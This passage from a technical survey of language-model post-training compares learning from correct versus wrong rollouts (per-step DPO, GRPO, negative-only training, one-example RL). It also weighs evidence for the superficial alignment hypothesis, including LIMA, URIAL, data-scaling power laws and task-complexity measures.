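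A developer with a weak model may therefore gain more by training on another model's responses than on all of its own model's responses. GroupDPO's main experiment trained 4B and 7B models on groups of responses from 16 models, several of them much stronger than the models being trained.

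## Whether wrong answers teach or mislead

Mathematics is a good subject for testing whether bad responses are worth training on, because a program can compare a model's final answer with the known one. This avoids the bias of a judge who prefers long or tidy answers. The labels are still rough, because an answer can be right despite bad reasoning, or wrong only because of an error in the last line.

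### How correct answers can mislead

In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems and solutions modelled on two benchmarks, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH. They then ran SFT on two 7B models with growing amounts of this data. The error rate fell roughly as $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, where $D$ is the number of problems, so doubling the data removed about 10% of the errors on GSM8K and 3% on MATH.

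For rejection fine-tuning, Setlur and colleagues used the same problems, sampled 100 solutions to each from the fine-tuned model, and kept up to four that were correct and different from each other. Training on these worked as well as SFT on twice as many problems. Part of the benefit came from the solutions being familiar to the model, as with GRAPE. Training on even one self-written solution per problem beat training on the one from GPT-4 or Gemini by more than a point.

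With the number of problems held at 8,000 or 16,000, increasing the number of correct solutions from 10,000 to 50,000 eventually stopped helping, and on GSM8K it made the model worse.

The likely cause is that the program checks only the final answer. In one problem, Betty has half the price of a $100 wallet, receives $15 from her parents and gets twice that from her grandparents. A model's solution correctly adds the gifts to get $45. It then multiplies 100 by 2 and states that Betty needs $200, but the next line does not use this figure. It halves 100 to get 50, and the solution reaches the right answer, that she needs $5 more. SFT makes every line of this solution more probable, including the one about $200. On another problem, the model might use such a wrong number in its later steps.

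To test this explanation, Setlur and colleagues inserted more of these spurious steps into correct solutions, choosing lines after which the model usually went wrong. Every solution still ended in the right answer, but the model trained on them did worse than the SFT model that had generated them.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Wrong solutions can help a model unlearn faulty steps, but only if the training method identifies those steps. The obvious approach, DPO on a correct solution and a wrong one, raises the probability of every line in the first and lowers the probability of every line in the second. In these experiments, it did no better than SFT and got worse as the number of problems grew. This may be partly because the loss lacked the extra SFT term that kept group-wise training from collapsing in GroupDPO.

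Setlur and colleagues instead estimate how much each step helps. Let $Q_i$ be the chance of reaching the right answer when the model continues from the end of step $i$. The step's advantage is the change it makes:

$$A_i = Q_i - Q_{i-1}$$

A step's advantage is the change in success rate from before the step to after it, estimated by sampling continuations at each point and counting successes. If 60% of continuations succeed after step 2 and only 10% after step 3, step 3 has an advantage of −0.5. The researchers let the model make five attempts and counted the best, which makes the estimates less noisy.

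Per-step DPO, the method of Setlur and colleagues, takes eight wrong solutions to each problem, cuts each one off after the first step where the chance of success is lowest, and pairs it with a complete correct solution. The sound steps before the cut still count as part of the worse response, so the method assigns credit to steps only approximately. In the exact version, both responses share the same opening and differ in the next step. Setlur and colleagues prove that DPO on suitably sampled pairs of this kind has the same ideal solution as a form of reinforcement learning that imitates each step with weight $\exp(A_i/\beta)$, where $A_i$ is the step's advantage. With $\beta = 0.1$, a step with an advantage of +0.1 gets a weight of 2.7, and one with an advantage of −0.5 gets 0.007.

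Setlur and colleagues claim an eight-fold gain in efficiency in their paper's title, based on their scaling curves. Per-step DPO on a given number of synthetic problems reached about the same error rate as SFT on eight times as many. The gain in accuracy is smaller than this suggests because the SFT curves are so flat. By the fitted exponents, eight times the data removes about 27% of the errors on GSM8K and 10% on MATH, which would lower a 50% error rate on MATH to 45%.

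The figure also counts only problems and leaves out computation. Eight wrong solutions of ten steps each have 80 points to evaluate, and five attempts at each point would mean 400 extra continuations for one problem. This is worthwhile if new problems are expensive and each continuation takes little compute.

In a toy path-finding task, per-step training improved a model that had gone through little SFT, but not one that had already memorised its training data. Continuations from the memorised solutions nearly always succeed, so the method identifies no step as bad.

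### How GRPO scores a group

The most widely used method for training on checkable answers does without step-by-step estimates. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, samples a group of rollouts for each prompt and scores each one against the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The same advantage $A_i$ multiplies the update on every token in a rollout, so tokens in above-average rollouts become more probable and tokens in below-average ones become less probable.

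Suppose 2 of 8 rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct rollout has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$ and each wrong one has $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. Other groups of eight work out as follows:

| Correct rollouts | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
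| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | none | none |

In any group that contains both correct and wrong answers, the rarer result gets the larger advantage, and each side carries half the total weight. In the worked example, two correct rollouts weighted at 1.73 each count as much as six wrong ones at 0.58 each.

When all eight rollouts are correct or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the group, as with All-Pairs.

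GRPO can still assign some credit to individual steps, because it compares many solutions. If two of eight rollouts are correct, the upward and downward pushes on the probability of a line that appears in all eight roughly cancel. They also roughly cancel for a line found in one correct rollout and three wrong ones, because solutions containing it succeed at the group's average rate of one in four. A line that appears only in wrong rollouts becomes less probable. Eight samples give a crude estimate of a line's value, and an irrelevant line can easily appear in both correct rollouts by luck.

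### Training on wrong answers alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested learning from correct answers and learning from wrong answers separately. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems from MATH, sampling eight responses per problem. One run only raised the probability of correct responses, and another only lowered the probability of wrong ones.

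They then gave each model up to 256 attempts at every test problem. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved on the first attempt and the percentage it solved at least once in 256. AIME is a mathematics competition for strong school students, and PPO is an older reinforcement learning method that uses a second model to estimate how well each rollout is going.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
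|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct rollouts only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong rollouts only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, with correct rollouts at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On MATH, training only on incorrect rollouts produced almost all of GRPO's improvement in first-attempt accuracy. After training only on correct rollouts, the model could no longer solve some problems that it had previously solved at least once in 256 tries. The AIME results at 256 attempts look similar, but the test has only 30 problems, so the difference between 53.3% and 46.7% is two problems.

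Zhu and colleagues explain the result by looking at single tokens. Suppose that at some point in a solution the model gives a probability of 0.6 to a wrong number, 0.3 to the right one and 0.1 to a third. If it samples the wrong number and training penalises it, the scores behind these probabilities change in proportion to

$$-0.6 \times (1 - 0.6) = -0.24, \qquad 0.6 \times 0.3 = +0.18, \qquad 0.6 \times 0.1 = +0.06$$

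When a wrong number is penalized, most of the probability it loses goes to the right number, because the model already ranked that number second. Rewarding a correct token instead lowers the probability of every alternative, including other valid ways to continue. A penalty also does little harm to tokens that already have a high probability. If a wrong solution contains an ordinary word with a probability of 0.99, the gradient on that word is only about 0.01. The penalty ends once the model stops sampling the mistake.

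That last point probably explains why these runs stayed stable while group-wise training on a fixed dataset collapsed without an SFT term. With a fixed dataset, the model keeps training on the same bad responses long after it has stopped generating them.

By the same arithmetic, the method should fail when the right number starts with a very low probability. If the right number has a probability of 0.01 and the third number, which is wrong, has 0.39, penalising the other wrong number raises the right one by 0.006 and the third by 0.234. Negative training therefore needs a model that already gives the right answer a fair probability, and Zhu and colleagues recommend their weighted version for models with strong prior knowledge, such as the Qwen family.

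The second experiment used Qwen3-4B, a model with a known hidden ability. It can answer directly or think at length first, and in thinking mode it solves 94.5% of MATH problems on the first attempt. When trained in direct mode, it reached 94.0% with wrong rollouts alone and 93.9% with GRPO, but it did not improve with correct rollouts alone.

### Training on correct answers alone

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, give a more favourable account of correct answers. They compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning in repeated rounds, using four rollouts per prompt and a pool of about 860,000 mathematics problems. They also tried an improved version of rejection fine-tuning that corrects for the model's drift since it wrote the responses and caps the size of each update. These are average accuracies on three benchmarks, over 16 attempts per problem:

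| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Correct rollouts only | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| Correct rollouts only, improved version | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| All rollouts, rewards of +1 and −1 | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| All rollouts except those in uniform groups | 56.4 | 28.5 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

Xiong and colleagues found that training on correct answers alone came within 0.2 points of GRPO on Qwen and 0.8 on Llama. This agrees with Zhu and colleagues' results better than the two papers' titles suggest. Zhu and colleagues also found correct-only training about two points behind GRPO on MATH when the model had a single attempt. The large losses appeared when it had many attempts, which Xiong and colleagues did not measure.

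Both teams also found that correct-only training made the model's output much less varied. In the experiments by Xiong and colleagues, correct-only training improved the model faster than GRPO for about 100 iterations, then slowed, and GRPO overtook it. When a change to the update cap kept the output more varied, this training also kept improving the model for longer. Wrong answers may therefore help more by keeping the model trying different solutions than by teaching it about a given problem.

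Training on all rollouts with rewards of +1 and −1 did worse than the improved correct-only method on both models. Compared with the plain correct-only method, it did worse on Llama and slightly better on Qwen. Xiong and colleagues attribute most of the harm to groups in which every rollout was wrong. Removing these groups gave the largest gain in their tests on Llama, while removing all-correct groups did little for the reward. With simple rewards, training on an all-wrong group lowers the probability of everything the model wrote without showing it a better answer. GRPO avoids this problem because every response in such a group gets an advantage of zero. GRPO's other distinguishing feature, dividing by the standard deviation, added little.

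One of their results does not fit this explanation well. Subtracting each group's mean reward without filtering also sets the advantages in an all-wrong group to zero, yet it did not raise the reward and made training less stable. Something other than removing bad gradients must explain the difference between that run and the filtered one.

Why Zhu and colleagues could train on all-wrong groups without harm is also unclear. Their problems were probably easier for the model, which already solved 63% of MATH test problems on the first attempt, so few groups of eight would have been entirely wrong. Xiong and colleagues used a larger pool that includes olympiad problems and sampled only four rollouts for each, which makes all-wrong groups more likely.

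### Choosing which rollouts to train on

DAPO, an open-source reinforcement learning system from 2025, explicitly drops uniform groups, in which the answers to a prompt are all right or all wrong. Under plain GRPO, these groups add nothing to the update but still take up room in the batch, and they become more common as the model learns to solve the easier problems every time. DAPO removes them and samples other prompts until the batch is full of groups with both right and wrong answers. Unlike a prompt that a curator has deleted from the dataset, a dropped prompt can be used later if the model's answers to it become mixed.

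Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, instead discard responses within a group. They generate many responses and train only on the subset whose rewards vary most. Processors can efficiently generate hundreds of responses in parallel, but updating the model on them takes far more memory. In one test, updates ran out of memory above 32 responses per processor, while generation kept getting more efficient per token up to 512.

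They prove that this subset always consists of some of the highest-scoring rollouts and some of the lowest. If 2 of 8 rollouts are correct and the subset holds 4, the method keeps both correct ones and any two of the six wrong ones. It then recalculates the advantages within the subset, which gives each correct rollout +1 and each wrong one −1.

Xu and colleagues tested this method on school mathematics, competition problems and chemistry, using Qwen and Llama models with 3B to 7B parameters. It reached ordinary GRPO's best accuracy at least 1.7 times faster. The comparison on several processors is the most relevant here because both methods generated 512 rollouts per prompt, but GRPO trained on all of them and the new method on only 128. Discarding three quarters of the finished rollouts saved time without lowering peak accuracy.

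The choice of rollouts to keep also mattered. Keeping both the highest- and lowest-scoring rollouts worked better than keeping only the highest-scoring ones, a random subset, or a subset spread evenly across the range of scores. Using more than about 64 rollouts added little benefit on the 3B model. These results support training on wrong answers, but they also suggest that the update doesn't need every response, since many of the wrong answers in a group are interchangeable.

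Some wrong answers also seem more instructive than others. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that near misses give a much stronger signal than random errors. The paper's own method trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning, then uses them as the bad examples. This fits the token arithmetic, since a penalty moves the most probability when the model is likely to make the mistake.

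Builders of SFT datasets have the opposite incentive. In *Know When To Fold 'Em*, Chowdhury, Zawad and Yan (2026) treat a wrong solution as waste and try to stop generating it as early as possible. They use simple rules to check the unfinished text for arithmetic errors, signs of made-up content and bad formatting, and abandon it at the first failure. On seven benchmarks this cut the tokens generated by 11% to 77%, mostly without loss of accuracy. A solution that stops at its first visible error closely resembles the shortened solutions that per-step DPO uses as bad examples, so a developer could generate fewer tokens and still keep the mistake for training.

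### Few prompts and very many rollouts

Reinforcement learning also has its own "less is more" results. Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *LIMR*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PPO on 8,523 problems from MATH and recorded the model's reward on each problem in every pass over the data. They then gave problem $i$ a score:

$$s_i = 1 - \frac{\sum_k (r_i^k - \bar r^k)^2}{\sum_k (1 - \bar r^k)^2}$$

Here $r_i^k$ is the reward on problem $i$ in pass $k$, and $\bar r^k$ is the average over all problems. A problem scores 1 if its reward matches the average in every pass. A problem that the model solves perfectly from the start scores 0, and one that it never solves can score below 0. Li and colleagues kept the 1,389 problems that scored above 0.6.

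When training restarted from the untrained model, which averaged 40.5 on three benchmarks, these problems raised the average to 58.1, compared with 57.0 for all 8,523 problems and 49.4 for a random 1,389. The lead over the full set is too small to mean much, because two of the benchmarks have only 30 and 40 questions, but a sixth of the problems clearly did as well as all of them. SFT on LIMO and s1, two curated sets of about the same size, left the model at 45.7 and 38.0.

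The selection requires a full training run first, so it saves nothing for a developer who wants to train only one model. It also reduces only the number of prompts. Li and colleagues still sampled eight responses per prompt each time and gave wrong answers negative rewards, so their model learned from its mistakes throughout training.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem. The model's accuracy on MATH500, a sample of 500 MATH problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as when it was trained on 1,209 problems that included this one. Its average over six benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7%, compared with 35.9% for the larger set.

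Training on a single problem still required many generated responses. Each batch contained 128 copies of the problem, with eight rollouts sampled for each copy, making 1,024 rollouts per step. The run on one of the best single problems reached its top MATH500 score after 1,860 steps, or about 1.9 million rollouts. The run on 1,209 problems peaked after 1,160 steps, or about 1.2 million rollouts, which is about 980 per problem. The single-problem run therefore used more generated responses than the larger run, even though it had only one prompt.

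Training accuracy on the single problem reached nearly 100% within 100 steps, but test accuracy kept rising for more than a thousand steps. GRPO's formula may partly explain this. When seven of eight rollouts are correct, the eighth has an advantage of −2.65, so rare mistakes still produce large updates. This would also explain why the later gains depended on an entropy bonus, a term in the loss that rewards the model for spreading its probability over more tokens. Without the bonus, the model made little progress after about step 150.

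The problem is easy. It asks for the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail, and the main step is finding the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7, but the answer key gives 12.8. Before training, the model answered 12.7 in 58% of attempts and 12.8 in 6%, so GRPO began by penalising most of its correct solutions.

Wang and colleagues varied the answer key and the loss to find out what was doing the work:

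| Training on the sail problem | Answer key | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.0 |
| Full loss | 12.8 | 74.8 |
| Full loss | 12.7 | 73.4 |
| Full loss | 4 | 57.0 |
| Full loss | 929725 | 64.4 |
| Reward term only, without the entropy bonus | 12.8 | 71.8 |
| Entropy bonus only, without any reward | – | 63.4 |

The entropy bonus alone added 27 points, more than two thirds of the full gain, without any information about which answers were right. The model almost never writes 929725, so with that key every answer in a group is wrong, the reward term has no effect, and the result is about the same as with the bonus alone. The key of 4 is worse because the model sometimes gives that answer, and GRPO then rewards it. A slightly wrong key did no damage, but a badly wrong one that the model could match lowered the score by about 18 points.

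Much of the improvement seems to come from fixing the form of the answers. In one example, the untrained model repeated a single word and never reached a final answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that format correction accounts for a large part of the gain from training on some single problems and on the full dataset, although the sail problem produced a clear gain beyond it. Each score in the table is also the best that any saved version of the model reached on that test, which inflates the scores of all the trained models.

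### Other models and later tests

The gains were much smaller outside the Qwen family. Training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on one problem raised its six-benchmark average from 17.5 to 19.0, while training on two problems raised it to 21.0 and on 1,209 problems to 19.8. A small set still did as well as a large one, but the largest gain was only 3.5 points.

Familiarity with the required format may explain part of the difference. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) describes training Llama models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With reinforcement learning alone, the models mostly guessed one expression and padded it with repetition or gibberish. After light SFT on a small set of examples of the answer format, Llama-3.2-3B learned from its rollouts much as the models in the main experiments did.

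*Mirage or Method?* (2025) tested training on a single logic puzzle with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When a model initially solved the puzzle in at least one of 16 attempts, its accuracy rose quickly, and it improved on other puzzles of the same type but not on other types. When a model never solved the puzzle, it learned nothing, as GRPO's formula predicts.

This transfer is narrower than what Wang and colleagues saw, where training on a geometry problem also helped with algebra. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports still broader transfer, with one well-chosen mathematics problem improving results in physics, chemistry and biology. A problem written to combine several subjects worked better than any natural one. School mathematics and science questions may share enough method and format for one example to bring out skills the model already has, whereas each type of logic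 puzzle needs its own procedure.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (March 2026), Qwen3-1.7B was trained on one problem at a time with no answer key. Its reward came from its own confidence, and on each of the six training problems the answer with the highest reward was usually wrong. Even so, during training the model began to solve two unseen problems that it had been getting wrong. According to the paper, this training makes the model more likely to give answers it already favoured, which helps wherever its confidence matches the truth. Two test problems are very few, but the result suggests that when training on a single problem raises a model's accuracy elsewhere, the model may not have learned anything from that problem's solution.

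## Does alignment training teach only style?

Because very small training sets have worked well, some researchers state the superficial alignment hypothesis in a stronger form. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues, based on fine-tuning with 1,000 reasoning examples, that no later training can bring out an ability that pretraining did not supply. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, split the hypothesis into a claim about knowledge, a claim about style, and a claim that a small number of examples is enough to bring a model to its best performance on a task. The case for small datasets depends on the third claim, but much of the evidence for the hypothesis supports only the first two.

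### Which words alignment changes

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared aligned models, token by token, with the pretrained models they came from. They gave an aligned model 1,000 prompts and had it answer with its most probable token at every step. At each position, they gave the pretrained model the prompt and the answer so far, then checked where the aligned model's next token ranked among the pretrained model's predictions.

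On average, the two models had the same first choice at 77.7% of positions, and the aligned model's token was among the pretrained model's top three at 92.2%. The tokens outside the top three were often words such as "However", "cannot", "Thank" and "Remember", used in greetings, transitions, refusals and disclaimers. Facts mostly appeared where the two models agreed. The models disagreed most at the start of an answer and less as it went on. Three pairs of 7B models, two aligned by SFT alone and one with RLHF, showed much the same pattern.

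This is good evidence that the aligned models' facts came from pretraining. It is weaker evidence that the pretrained model could have written the answers itself, because at each step that model continued a text the aligned model had begun well, and never had to choose an approach or recover from its own mistakes. The few positions where the models differ can also matter a lot. In a 200-token answer, 7.8% is about 16 tokens, and in a mathematics solution one different number is enough to make the answer wrong.

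### Aligning a model with a prompt

If alignment only selects a style, a prompt might have the same effect without training. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a fixed prompt of 1,011 tokens placed before every question. It describes a helpful and harmless assistant and gives three example questions with answers. The answers imitate ChatGPT's style, with a friendly opening, a numbered list where one fits and a short summary. In one example, the assistant refuses to suggest ways to torture a friend who stole money, but offers sympathy and better suggestions.

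They graded the answers to 1,000 prompts from 1 to 5 on six qualities, using GPT-4 for five of them and ChatGPT for safety. These are the averages:

| Pretrained model | With a plain question template | With URIAL | Official fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Three examples in a prompt thus did about as well as the developers' fine-tuning, and slightly better on the two stronger models. Much of this performance came from style. When the prompt had ordinary, plainly written examples and no description of the assistant, Llama-2-7B averaged only 3.18.

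The test rewards the qualities the prompt was designed to produce, since AI judges tend to favour well-organised answers. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* found that URIAL did worse on MT-Bench than fine-tuning, especially with more capable pretrained models. Lin and colleagues themselves write that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need training. Their results show that a pretrained model can adopt an assistant's manner with almost no data, but not how well it performs on tasks where manner matters little.

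### Accuracy rises as a power law

Raghavendra and colleagues chose tasks of that kind. They fine-tuned pretrained models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on training sets that grew from 100 examples up to as many as 10,000. The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), programming, following precise instructions, and multihop questions, which require finding one fact in order to look up another. On all of them, performance rose roughly as

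$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

where $P$ is the score in per cent, $D$ is the number of examples, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model and task. A larger $b$ means a flatter curve. For Llama-3-8B on mathematics, $a$ is 19.47 and $b$ is 7.66, so the curve gives

$$19.47 \times 1{,}000^{1/7.66} \approx 48\%$$

with 1,000 examples. The measured score was 46.5%. With the full 7,500 examples the curve gives 62%. Working out the same sums for the other tasks shows how much the value of extra data varies:

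| Task for Llama-3-8B | $a$ | $b$ | Curve at 100 examples | Curve at 1,000 | Relative gain from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 19.47 | 7.66 | 36% | 48% | 35% |
| Multihop questions | 11.54 | 7.77 | 21% | 28% | 34% |
| Instructions, Conifer data | 31.06 | 11.90 | 46% | 56% | 21% |
| Instructions, Dolly data | 30.94 | 21.12 | 38% | 43% | 12% |
| Programming | 27.14 | 23.43 | 33% | 36% | 10% |

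Both instruction rows use the same test. Conifer's prompts contain constraints like those in the test and Dolly's do not, so better-suited data gave higher scores and made additional examples more useful.

The law applies only to the range tested. For mathematics, it would exceed 100% beyond about 280,000 examples, which is impossible. The fit is also loose in places. Llama-3-8B scored 36% on multihop questions after 1,000 examples, well above the curve's 28%, although that test has only 100 questions.

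The results still suggest that pretraining accounts for most of a model's performance. According to the fitted curves, Llama-3-70B scores about 53% on mathematics with 100 examples, which is higher than the 8B model's score with 1,000. Better pretrained models also stayed ahead at every amount of data. However, the results are evidence against the third claim, because scores on mathematics and multihop questions showed no sign of levelling off at 1,000 examples.

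### When the judge prefers the wrong answers

Raghavendra and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and compared it with copies trained on 1,000 examples of each task. GPT-4o chose between the models' answers, using the LIMA paper's own instructions for judges:

| Test | Accuracy, LIMA data | Accuracy, task data | Judge preferred LIMA data | Judge preferred task data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
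| Mathematics | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multihop questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On mathematics, the model that was a third as accurate as the other won almost every comparison, excluding ties. Its answers read like a chatbot's, while the other model's followed the terse format of its training data, with short sub-questions and a row of symbols before the final number. The multihop result shows that a judge doesn't always favor the less accurate model, but LIMA's plateau also depends on an AI judge's scores.

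To see what was improving, the researchers had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors levelled off after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full dataset. This is the clearest evidence that the hypothesis holds for format but fails for reasoning. They also report that the total number of mistakes correlates more closely with reasoning errors ($r^2$ of 0.98 on mathematics) than with formatting errors (0.93), but this adds little because the comparison has only four versions of the model and any wrong answer is likely to contain faulty reasoning.

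Their last experiment tested whether fine-tuning can add knowledge. They collected 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's training data ended and fine-tuned the pretrained model on one question about each. It then answered 65% of these questions correctly, and 37% of harder questions that required combining the event with another fact. A copy that had first trained on 2,700 older questions, a third of which also required combining facts, scored 81% and 55%. The 65% and 81% scores partly measure memory, since both models had trained on those questions. The rise from 37% to 55% is more interesting, because the 2,700 questions contained nothing about the events.

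A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the model learned a format from the 2,700 questions, namely working in steps. This reply is hard to refute because Zhou and colleagues never said whether step-by-step reasoning counts as a format or an ability.

### More good data kept helping

Even on open-ended answers, where the hypothesis does best, LIMA's plateau is not the general rule. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, found steady gains from more data a few months after LIMA, and Chunting Zhou, LIMA's first author, was one of them. Their method starts from good answers and works back to the questions:

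1. Fine-tune LLaMA on 3,200 human-written examples in reverse, so that it learns to write a prompt for a given answer.
2. Have this model write a prompt for each of 502,000 passages from the web.
3. Fine-tune another copy on the same 3,200 examples in the usual direction and have it rate every new prompt and answer out of 5.
4. Train on the highest-rated examples, rate everything again with the improved model, and train once more.

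The second round of rating left 41,821 examples with a score of at least 4.5. Training on unfiltered examples did not improve the 7B model, no matter how many were used. With filtered examples, its win rate against an older OpenAI model kept rising as more were added, and neither the 7B nor the 65B model had levelled off at 40,000 examples. The finished 65B model won 83.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 is the judge, compared with 62.7% for LIMA.

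For each of eight datasets, Li and colleagues also fitted the 7B model's win rate $w$ to $w = \alpha \log N + C$, where $N$ is the number of examples. The slope $\alpha$ was 6.95 for their own data, 2.86 for LIMA's, 1.99 for Alpaca's and 0.22 for FLAN v2, a large collection of conventional language tasks. The win rate therefore rose somewhat with the number of examples even for LIMA's data.

This result only partly conflicts with LIMA, whose plateau appeared when the number of examples grew but their variety did not. Here the web passages added variety as well as quantity, with recipes, product descriptions and other kinds of text that the 3,200 examples lacked. The web answers were also about 50% longer than the original ones, which may have made the judge's assessment more favorable.

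One benchmark result favours the hypothesis. Fine-tuning on 45,000 examples raised the 65B model's MMLU score from 54.8 to 59.0 when the prompt contained no sample questions. The pretrained model scored 63.4 with five sample questions in its prompt. Since these helped more than fine-tuning did, the gain from fine-tuning probably came from learning how to take the test.

### The shortest program that does the task

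In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the ambiguity of "knowledge" and "format" by asking instead how much information someone must add to a pretrained model before it does a task well.

A task $T$ consists of a range of inputs, how often each comes up, and a rule for scoring outputs. Its complexity at a score $\delta$ is the length in bits of the shortest program $P$ that reaches that score:

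$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

A program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems from scratch would be very long because it must handle English as well as arithmetic. The conditional complexity $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches the score when it can use a model's weights $\theta$, which don't count toward its length. The difference between the shortest program's length without the weights and its length with them is how much information the model contains about the task. The hypothesis is that many useful tasks are complex without a pretrained model but simple with one.

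Nobody can compute the shortest program, but any working program gives an upper limit on its length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built three kinds, each based on an argument that people already make for the hypothesis:

| What the program carries | What it does with the model |
|---|---|
| Compressed training examples | Unpacks them, fine-tunes the model on them and answers the questions |
| Adapter weights, a small set of extra parameters | Attaches them to the model and answers the questions |
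| A compressed prompt | Puts it before each question |

A small dataset, a small change to the parameters and a short prompt are thus three ways of writing a short program, and their lengths can be measured on the same scale. The model itself compresses the data, so examples to which it already assigns high probability take few bits.

They tested SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B from a late stage of pretraining, and found these scores:

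| Task | Model | Score | Program length |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Olmo 3 32B | 72.2% | 545 bytes |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Olmo 3 32B | 78.4% | 151 kilobytes |
| English to French (BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations) | Olmo 3 7B | 34.43 | 499 bytes |
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | All three | Each model's best | Slightly over 1.25 megabytes |

Without any adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems, and Olmo 3 7B scored 22.63 on translation. Prompts mostly gave the best results at the shortest lengths, training examples at medium lengths, and adapters at the longest. The 151 kilobytes are about the size of one photograph, while these models trained on terabytes of text.

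The jump from under 30% to 72% with half a kilobyte also casts doubt on one of Raghavendra's comparisons. If a pretrained model can fail most school problems because it lacks a hint about the expected answer, the LIMA-trained model's 14.7% may also partly reflect an unfamiliar format. Format can't explain the steady rise from 100 examples to 7,500, since formatting errors had stopped falling by 100.

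Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer the power-law result by including the target score in their definition of superficial adaptation. A model may need very little information to reach 78% and far more to reach 95%, so slow gains at high scores are consistent with large gains at low ones. Their largest programs barely improved on 78.4%. The reply is fair, but it means dropping the claim that a few examples bring a model to its best performance. They also decline to say how short a program must be, or how high a score, for the adaptation to count as superficial, so no single result could refute their version.

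### What later training changes

They measured the same curves before and after the developers' own post-training (all training after pretraining). Before post-training, reaching a good score sometimes took a very large program. SmolLM3's mathematics score, for example, kept rising until the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the whole model. After post-training, making the program longer than about a kilobyte hardly improved scores. Post-training had put into the weights information that a long program would otherwise have had to supply.

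Post-training had also raised the scores. With the best program, the pretrained SmolLM3 solved 58.4% of the mathematics problems, even though some of the programs retrained every parameter on 395,000 examples. The post-trained model solved 82.8%. A better program for the pretrained model may exist, and the developers had included GSM8K's training questions in their post-training data. Even so, the 24-point gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that post-training only makes existing abilities easier to reach.

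*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compares what six pretrained models and their post-trained versions represent internally with what they answer. Laubrock measured the representations with probes, simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's internal activity. One task was to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. The probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and often ranked them the wrong way round. Post-training made the answers worse on average.

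On a second task, judging whether statements with and without "not" were true, the effect was the opposite. Probes could distinguish true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several pretrained models answered badly, and post-training fixed their answers.

Laubrock considers this largely consistent with the hypothesis, because the models represented the text in much the same way before and after alignment training. But "style" is a poor name for what changed. A model that starts giving true answers about facts it already represented has learned something other than a tone of voice, even though it has learned no new facts. In the two models with saved versions from each training stage, the altered weights behind the authorship result were in the early layers, so the change was not confined to the last steps of processing.

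### Whether a true hypothesis would make 1,000 examples enough

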